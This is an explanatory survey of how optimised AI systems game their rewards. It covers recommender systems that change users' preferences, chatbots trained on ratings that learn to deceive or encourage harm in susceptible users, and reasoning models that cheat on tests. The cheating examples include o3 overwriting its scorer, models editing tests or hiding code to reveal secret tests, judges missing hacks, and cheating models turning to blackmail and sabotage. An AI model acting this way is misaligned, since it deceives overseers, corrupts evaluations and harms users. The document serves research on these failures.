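GPT-4o flattered people who already liked flattery. The AI in Bostrom's face-paralysis case goes further and gets its smiles by altering the people who smile. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles each user sees, have been well placed to do a mild version of this, because they serve the same people day after day and can learn from every click.

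### Russell's claim about clicks

Stuart Russell claimed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that recommenders already change people in this way. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. Russell says the solution for a program that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the program gains by making people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

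A program can learn to make people easier to satisfy only if its reward covers repeated sessions, because changing someone increases the reward only in later sessions. What the program shows people must also influence what they want. Finally, its learning method must be able to detect this influence, even though the effect on any one person may be slow and hard to separate from everything else in their life.

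The question's poster accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change people to make them easier to satisfy, but doubted that current systems did. Changing people is hard, so the gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from working out what people already like. The poster also distinguished new preferences from new information. If YouTube recommends a channel you hadn't seen before and you watch forty of its videos, your tastes may not have changed at all.

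Some platforms have tried training that could meet the first condition. According to the same page, Facebook experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, using a method that can take later rewards into account. It was unclear whether a method based only on the immediate response would have done just as well.

### A long horizon by accident

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can become more accurate either by getting better at predicting its users or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second includes driving off unpredictable users, which would make the remaining users look more extreme without changing anybody's mind.

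The obvious safeguard is to reward the system only for its immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more on the current turn but a full point less on the next. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did.

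The researchers then trained many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Agents that cooperated tended to score better over time, so they were more likely to be copied. A company that tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the highest monthly engagement may be doing something similar, even if each version learns only from immediate rewards.

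They also built a toy simulation of news recommendation, in which showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users became less loyal if they disliked what they saw. Copying the best recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy caused extra change, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't find the strategy of changing users' interests to make them easier to predict.

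Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. The rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Polarising people to collect clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use *user tampering* to mean manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to increase later engagement. They distinguish it from tampering with the reward function. A click still counts for what the engineers decided, but the recommendations have changed the person clicking. Face paralysis differs from wireheading in the same way.

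Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a program that recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

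The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they were unlikely to click on, before switching to left-wing articles in the second half to collect clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists in the simulation, and it mostly showed them what they already liked.

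Changing a user's preferences can increase total clicks. Suppose the program shows a strongly left-wing user seven right-wing articles, and this raises their interest in left-wing articles to its maximum. Showing the seven articles reduces expected clicks by about 2.1, but the user's stronger preference adds about 5.3 over the next 15 recommendations.

A much simpler program did about as well, however. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, which would have polarised some users by chance, and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing deliberate polarisation when a less manipulative policy was nearly as good. But if real users were like the simulated ones, a company could also give up deliberate polarisation without losing much.

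### Estimating the change before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted companies to predict how a recommender would change people before deploying it. They trained a model on users' past choices and used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. For comparison, they estimated how preferences would develop under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

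They could then judge the same recommendations by three sets of preferences. The figures below are total engagement scores for simulated users, and the researchers calculated them using the users' true preferences:

| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
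| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up enjoying things that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalties mostly prevented this, but engagement was about 30% lower than without them and about 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender. A company that sells advertising might not accept that.

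These results depend on the simulated users, who tended to adopt preferences that were easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

### Which version of the person decides?

Penalising a change in preferences requires deciding whether the earlier or the later preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a recommender that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob gives the first one a rating of −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates the later ones at +100 each. The recommender could add up his ratings in at least three ways:

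$$\text{at the time: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \text{original: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here θₜ is Bob's state of mind at step *t*, θ₀ is his original state of mind and θ_H is his final one. *R* is the rating he would give action *a* in situation *s* while in a given state of mind.

If Bob's ratings count as he gives them, the recommender scores higher by converting him once it can show him at least three conspiracy theories. If only his final state of mind counts, it scores higher by converting him even if there is time for just one. If his original ratings count, it doesn't convert him, but it would try to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one, even if he later had doubts.

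Hibbard's 2014 proposal to score futures by people's present values resembles the rule that uses original ratings. That rule doesn't always protect people from being changed. In a second example, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards influence that people might object to or forbids too much. One of their suggestions is that the AI should act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with the AI doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI would have to do nothing in Bob's case.

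Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow manipulation but may encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets clicks today and makes people distrust the platform later, so only a system rewarded for later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The 2024 paper likens standard RLHF to the rule that uses final ratings, because people judge a reply after reading it. If the reply misleads or flatters them, it has already done so by the time they rate it. Carroll and colleagues support their argument with theory and invented examples, not data from people. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory for doing so, people help friends whose preferences change.

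### What happened to people on real feeds

Simulations can show that a program learns to make its users easier to satisfy when the simulated users change in the way the programmers specified. Researchers have to experiment on people to learn whether real users change this way.

According to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*, a large early study with Meta found that switching off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

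Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the switch in both directions and got a different result. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

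Switching the algorithm off changed almost nothing. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called this asymmetry their most striking finding. It could explain the Facebook result, because an algorithm may already have had its effect by the time researchers switch it off. But switching the algorithm on or off didn't significantly change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

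Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the content of the feed instead of switching the algorithm on or off. During the 2024 US election campaign, they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down some users' feeds and added more of these posts to other users' feeds.

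On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large.

Neither version of the feed had a statistically significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they visited, reposted or liked things. The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, but it provides no evidence that X would gain many clicks by making people more hostile.

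Engagement also fails to measure some things that matter to users. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that a recommender predicts clicks while its designers hope it is identifying preferences, and that people can click mindlessly. While using the less hostile feed, Piccardi's participants rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale, yet their engagement hardly differed, so X couldn't have told from its usual statistics which feed made people angrier. Lower anger doesn't prove that participants preferred the less hostile feed, however, since some people may want to read things that anger them.

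### Four explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a platform's users click on far more angry political posts than they did a year ago. At least four things could have happened:

| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed its users | People became angrier | Their views also differ away from the platform, and stay different when the feed changes back |
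| Users changed the system | People were already angry, and the recommender learned this | The recommender's choices follow changes in people's views instead of preceding them |
| Producers adapted | Writers noticed that anger gets promoted and wrote more of it | Angry posts also become more common in a chronological feed |
| Only exposure changed | The recommender showed more angry posts to people whose tastes stayed the same | Clicks fall again as soon as the feed changes back |

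Random assignment in the X experiment rules out the second explanation for the difference between the groups, because people's existing views didn't determine which feed they got. The experiment provides little evidence about the third, because both groups drew on the same supply of posts.

The first and fourth explanations are harder to separate. Opinions did change, and they stayed changed after people left the algorithmic feed. But the algorithm had also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. Their chronological feeds would then have included those activists' posts, so continued exposure may partly explain why their opinions didn't change back.

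Even a lasting change of mind wouldn't confirm Russell's claim, because X's algorithm might promote conservative posts for the clicks they get today and change some readers as a side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a stricter test, which is whether the recommender would have learned to make different choices if its recommendations had no effect on what people want. None of these field experiments can test this. The average effect on X also went in one direction, whereas the simulated recommender pushed people on each side further towards their own side.

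So recommenders can change people's opinions to some extent, and in simulations they can learn to do so to increase their reward. Russell may be right about real platforms, but these experiments don't show that he is.

### Chatbots that find the susceptible users

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a news feed does, because it can write anything to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI later added in its GPT-4o update. Other language models simulated the users. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

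They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, some users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a flight booking failed, users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to make them doubt whether they wanted to travel.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
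- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

The model behaved well almost everywhere at first, but it learned these methods within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

Realistically, not every therapy user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them susceptible and gave the model background information about each user. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it gave opposite kinds of advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in their character traits. The descriptions of susceptible users often implied that they were gullible, but the effect didn't depend on this hint.

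When a model mistreats only susceptible users, the problem is hard to find. Even if it mistreats all of them and they account for 2% of conversations, a random check of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little to reduce it, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which could make developers overconfident. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead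 tried harder to talk people out of travelling.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them susceptible. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. But they do show that a small minority could be enough for a model to learn this behavior, if it can distinguish those users from the rest. A model trained on ratings from paid contractors usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its response, so it can't target them in this way.

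Only the conversations about trying something harmful closely resemble changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. In those, the model got better ratings by influencing what users did, and the outcome of their actions changed how they felt. The researchers acknowledge that this was one of their less realistic set-ups. In the therapy conversations, the model looked for people who were already easy to please, and in the booking conversations it hid a failure. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, which might have given the models more time to change people, training became unstable and the models didn't become noticeably more harmful.

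### How far this resembles face paralysis

In all these cases, a system can improve its score by changing the person who supplies the signal. The simulated recommender made people more likely to click, and Bostrom's AI makes them unable to stop smiling. This can happen even if the system correctly identifies clicks and smiles.

The methods differ in how much force they use, since people can close an app but can't refuse to have their faces paralysed. Being able to close the app protects some people more than others, though, and Williams's chatbot learned to identify those least likely to resist.

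Bostrom's AI also knows what it is doing. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had no representation of anyone's opinions, only a record of what it had shown and what people had clicked on, but it still learned to polarise users. It is harder to say whether the chatbots intended anything. When Williams and colleagues let one write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes proposed deceiving people for their own benefit. The researchers warn that such writing may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

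The changes in real people were also small, and some faded quickly. The extra anger in Piccardi's experiment was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. The political changes on X were more persistent, since switching the algorithm off did not reverse them. But users could still unfollow the activists, whereas the people in Bostrom's thought experiment cannot undo what was done to their faces.

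In one respect, however, a change in preferences is harder to correct than a paralysed face. Bostrom's victims would presumably still object to their paralysis, and anyone who examined them could find that out. Bob the conspiracy theorist sincerely wants more conspiracy theories, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. His case is closer to the problem Hibbard conceded in 2012, in which an AI makes people easier to satisfy.

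## Training on fixed tests of success after human feedback

Unlike a person using a recommender, a unit test has no preferences that a model can change. It runs a program on chosen inputs and passes it only if the results match the expected ones, however persuasive the accompanying message is. Rewarding a model for passing such checks is *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, which many researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

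Training on fixed tests of success removes the human reaction, such as a smile, from the objective. But it returns to an objective that somebody wrote down in advance, as Bostrom's programmers did.

### Many attempts and one check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in unusual detail. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked code by running it against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, weighted equally with the reward for passing these checks.

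The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A*ᵢ is the weight that sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, ignoring the reward for format. If four of the 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its weight is about 3.9. If all pass or all fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

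DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. The model made multiple attempts at each question, more than five million in total. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked solutions, yet the model learned to write longer reasoning, check its work and try other approaches.

The same arithmetic can favour cheating. As an invented example, suppose a model solves half of its easy problems honestly and passes the check with a trick on another 1%. One pass in 51 then comes from the trick. If the model succeeds honestly on hard problems 0.5% of the time and the trick still works 1% of the time, two passes in three come from the trick, and each gets a large weight because so few other attempts in its group pass. Wen's reading model, which had little chance of learning to be right, was in a similar position.

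### Why DeepSeek left out the reward model

DeepSeek decided against using a neural reward model to score the reasoning as well as the answers because it had seen reward hacking with such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

DeepSeek used reward models in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, for general questions that have no answer key. But it added them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, as you would expect from Gao's curves.

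Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had made a similar contrast in August 2024. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the kinds of answers people seem to like. He said the real objective is to solve the problem, just as the objective in Go is to win. He said that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game the reward model. But he thought nobody had convincingly done real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because it is hard to define winning for a summary or a joke.

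DeepSeek published its results five months later. They only partly answer Karpathy, because they are strongest in mathematics and code, where people can define winning.

DeepSeek also trusted its checks enough to let the policy move a long way. It set the KL penalty weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. These settings make sense if a high score always means success, but if it doesn't, they do little to keep the policy near its starting point.

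### Passing without doing the job

A program can pass a set of tests without working correctly, whereas the rules of Go fully determine who has won. If the tests check only whether a program can tell if 7, 8 and 9 are prime, it can pass by storing three answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Training can lead to the unwanted result even if it scores no higher than the wanted one, as long as it is easier to reach.

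METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes much more elaborate cases. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its work with one that always gave a perfect score. That is closer to wireheading than anything a flattering chatbot does, although the score in METR's test had no effect on o3's training.

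METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of them. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have suggested the idea of cheating and made it easier. The tasks may also have been harder. METR knows of only one case of similar cheating by the people who tried its tasks, though they had a financial incentive to score well.

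It is often hard to tell a cheat from an ingenious solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises primes, while a test requires the function to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by cheating.

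GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong answer. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or returned an object that registered as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

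These figures don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on tasks it can do. The models had up to ten submissions and were repeatedly told they had failed, which would encourage them to look for another way to pass. When Zhong and colleagues let them stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

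Instructions also affected how often models cheated, though not reliably. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the larger projects, stricter wording reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. Telling a model what to do when it gets stuck may work better than forbidding it to cheat.

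### When the measurement depends on the cheating

A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests, for example. The estimate depended enormously on how METR counted such attempts:

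| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Every task had an automatic score, but people still had to decide which successes to believe.

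METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if later models simply looked better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says they didn't change its conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that, in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a test's scorer to accept their cheating.

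The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked that summer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each tested 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more, and AISI thinks the details of training, including alignment training, matter a lot.

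Later tests produced a much wider range. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, plants a file containing the answer where the model may find it. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model and 78% for Grok. But 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on an earlier set of results, says the instructions didn't expressly forbid using the file. It may therefore have been unclear whether using it was allowed.

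The newest figures, from December 2026, come from the security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench, so we can't treat either figure as its general rate of cheating. Still, the models differ so much on the same test that cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training on checks. Some developers have found a way to greatly reduce it, or at least the kind these tests detect.

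### When cheating spreads

A model that stores test answers has little in common with one that wants to take over, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked cheating to more worrying behavior. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the study found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

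The most reliable remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to add an instruction during training saying that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but they didn't develop the broader misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, gave the model hints about how to cheat, and trained it for only 24 steps. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then put these models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules to gain more influence.

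The cheating models behaved worse than models that hadn't learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, such as one saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to cheat, as did models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed.

What a model learns from cheating seems to depend partly on what the cheating means in context. Someone hired to pick a lock doesn't learn from the job that they are a burglar. A language model is trained on a lot of text about people who cheat and what else they tend to do, so rewarding it for cheating may strengthen those other behaviors as well as the particular trick.

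This differs from the smile stories, in which one badly chosen goal causes all the damage. Nobody rewarded these models for blackmail, and blackmail didn't help them pass a programming test. A fixed test could directly reward only harmless behavior and still change the model's character.

Inoculation prompting has limits. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

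Jose and Stastny also tried to teach models that cheating could be acceptable before the models learned to cheat. They trained them on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The models then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after they learned to cheat, they behaved worse than models that hadn't read the documents. Their runs averaged between 0.37 and 0.55 across ten measures of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The models' stated attitude to reward hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how further training would change their behaviour.

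All of these models received deliberately faulty tasks and hints about how to exploit them, and AI judges assessed their behaviour in contrived scenarios. The experiments show that cheating can cause broader misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in models that companies release.

### Knowing better and repairing the test

In an old example of specification gaming, a program playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. That program had no concept of a race, but METR argues that a similar lack of understanding doesn't explain the behavior of newer models. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics program, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

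This supports Hibbard's and Barnett's view that machines can learn what people mean. Developers can also use a model that recognises cheating to help detect it. But this is little reassurance about motivation, because a model could know what its makers want without caring about it, like Bensinger's genie.

The models don't always recognise their own cheating. On some tasks, o3 reliably thought that it had done what the user intended. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models in AISI's tests called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, and often didn't discuss it in their visible reasoning. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether something would be cheating and did it anyway. In CheatBench, for example, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found another agent's results,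 wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

Developers can also repair their checks. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports how often agents used several loopholes before the developers closed them. Agents read the project's history, where they could find the finished solution, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. The developers hid the history while the agent worked, withheld the tests until grading, and reversed any changes to them. They also found that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself had installed the correct solution, so the agent got credit regardless of what it did.

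*Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes checks designed for submitted code that may be hostile. The grader rebuilds the program from its source and runs it without giving it permission to read the expected answers or write the reward. Some tests are altered versions of public ones, so memorised answers won't pass. The developers also attacked their own graders to look for remaining gaps.

These repairs resemble banning one method of producing smiles after another, but they are more likely to work because developers control almost everything the agent can touch and can run the grader on a separate computer. They have no comparable way to put people's faces out of reach of a machine that works among them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although it also made the models worse at the original tasks.

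Some tests are too easy to satisfy, and closing a loophole does not fix them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares lenient checkers with an exact measure of success. In its experiments on small models, training against one lenient checker gave worse true results than training on exact rewards in every repetition, though the difference was not always significant. A second kind led to even more hacking.

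Some developers therefore use another model to look for cheating. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that checked submissions after they passed the tests in Beam's training. Submissions it classified as successful hacks received no reward. How much cheating this catches depends on the judge. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger projects. Out of ten cheating solutions that passed the tests, a judge that caught 65% would still miss three or four.

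METR warns that this kind of penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the judge doesn't notice. Under DeepSeek's weighting, a zero pushes the model away from a detected cheat whenever other attempts in the group score higher, while an undetected cheat gets the full reward. METR suggests using the monitor to find a loophole and then fixing the scorer, without punishing the model. Beam's developers used the penalty, but they also used judges to find faulty tasks and gaps in the tests.

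### Rewards from the world

Most things people want have no automatic test of success. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 essay, they predicted an "era of experience" in which agents learn mainly from the results of their actions. They expect these agents to keep learning over long periods instead of through short conversations.

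Silver and Sutton want to base rewards on an action's consequences rather than on human "prejudgement", in which someone rates the action before seeing how it turns out. *Experience Is More Than Reward* gives the example of a health agent that could observe whether a user's sleep improved. Silver and Sutton would also use feedback from the user, such as how satisfied they are with the results, to adjust which measurements count.

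Training on fixed tests of success would help with some of the failures of RLHF. A confident but useless sleep plan might impress a rater, but it would fail a test of whether people slept better. A good plan that experts would have dismissed could also succeed, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did. MONA takes the opposite approach and relies on an overseer's foresight.

Hibbard wanted something similar more than 20 years earlier. His machine would also have learned from effects in the world, and by 2004 he wanted it to keep learning what people considered happiness. Silver and Sutton's version is more flexible because it can combine many measurements for a particular user's goal. But a health agent rewarded for longer sleep could secretly give the user a sedative, and the sleep tracker would still be accurate, just as Hibbard's recogniser would have been accurate about people on euphoride.

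The user's feedback might reveal this, because people often wake up feeling terrible after taking a sedative. Developers could then add alertness to the reward. But an agent that learns for years from the same person's satisfaction can also learn to lower that person's expectations. Hibbard acknowledged a version of this problem in 2012.

Steven Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He shares their forecast but strongly disagrees that people already know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey us or care about our welfare. He says nobody has a reward function that would stop such a superintelligent agent from trying to kill its programmers and users. In the later discussion, he guessed that a solution probably exists, because some clever and ambitious people have good values.

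His objection is close to Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, but it doesn't depend on a machine mistaking little mannequins for people and would apply even if every measurement were correct. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that failures of this kind will "come roaring back" because programmers write the reward functions for such agents in code, not in natural language.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a reward function written in code can call a language model. Barnett made this point about values in general, and Beam's judge already reads submissions and decides what they were meant to do. Byrnes could answer that a powerful agent will search for the judge's mistakes, as Bukharin's attacker did with reward models. But then the difficulty comes from the strength of the search, and writing the reward in English wouldn't remove it.

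### Fixed, learned or both

Developers still use learned judgement alongside training on fixed tests. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies that another language model had compared, so the human approval it reflected was mostly second-hand. Beam required a solution to satisfy both the tests and a judge.

A rubric is a mixture by itself. "Mentions the main side effects" is a fixed criterion, yet the model marking the reply still has to decide which side effects are the main ones. Each kind of signal can go wrong in its own way:

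| Source of the reward | Fixed or learned? | How a system could score well without doing what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers and unit tests | Fixed | Store the answers or alter the scorer |
| Rubric marked by a model | Fixed criteria, learned marking | Write something that only seems to meet each criterion |
| Reward model | Learned, then usually frozen during a run | Flatter, pad or find text it wrongly scores highly |
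| Judge that looks for cheating | Learned | Cheat in a way it doesn't recognise |
| Measurements from the world | Fixed instruments, often with a learned or adjustable choice of what counts | Change the measurement, or change the person |

How developers combine fixed tests with a reward model affects how easily a system can exploit them. If they use tests for code and a reward model for conversation, the system can cheat on the tests and flatter users in conversation. Requiring a program to pass the tests and also satisfy a judge makes cheating harder, unless both miss the same kinds of cheating. Adding the scores would be less strict, because a persuasive explanation could make up for a failed test.

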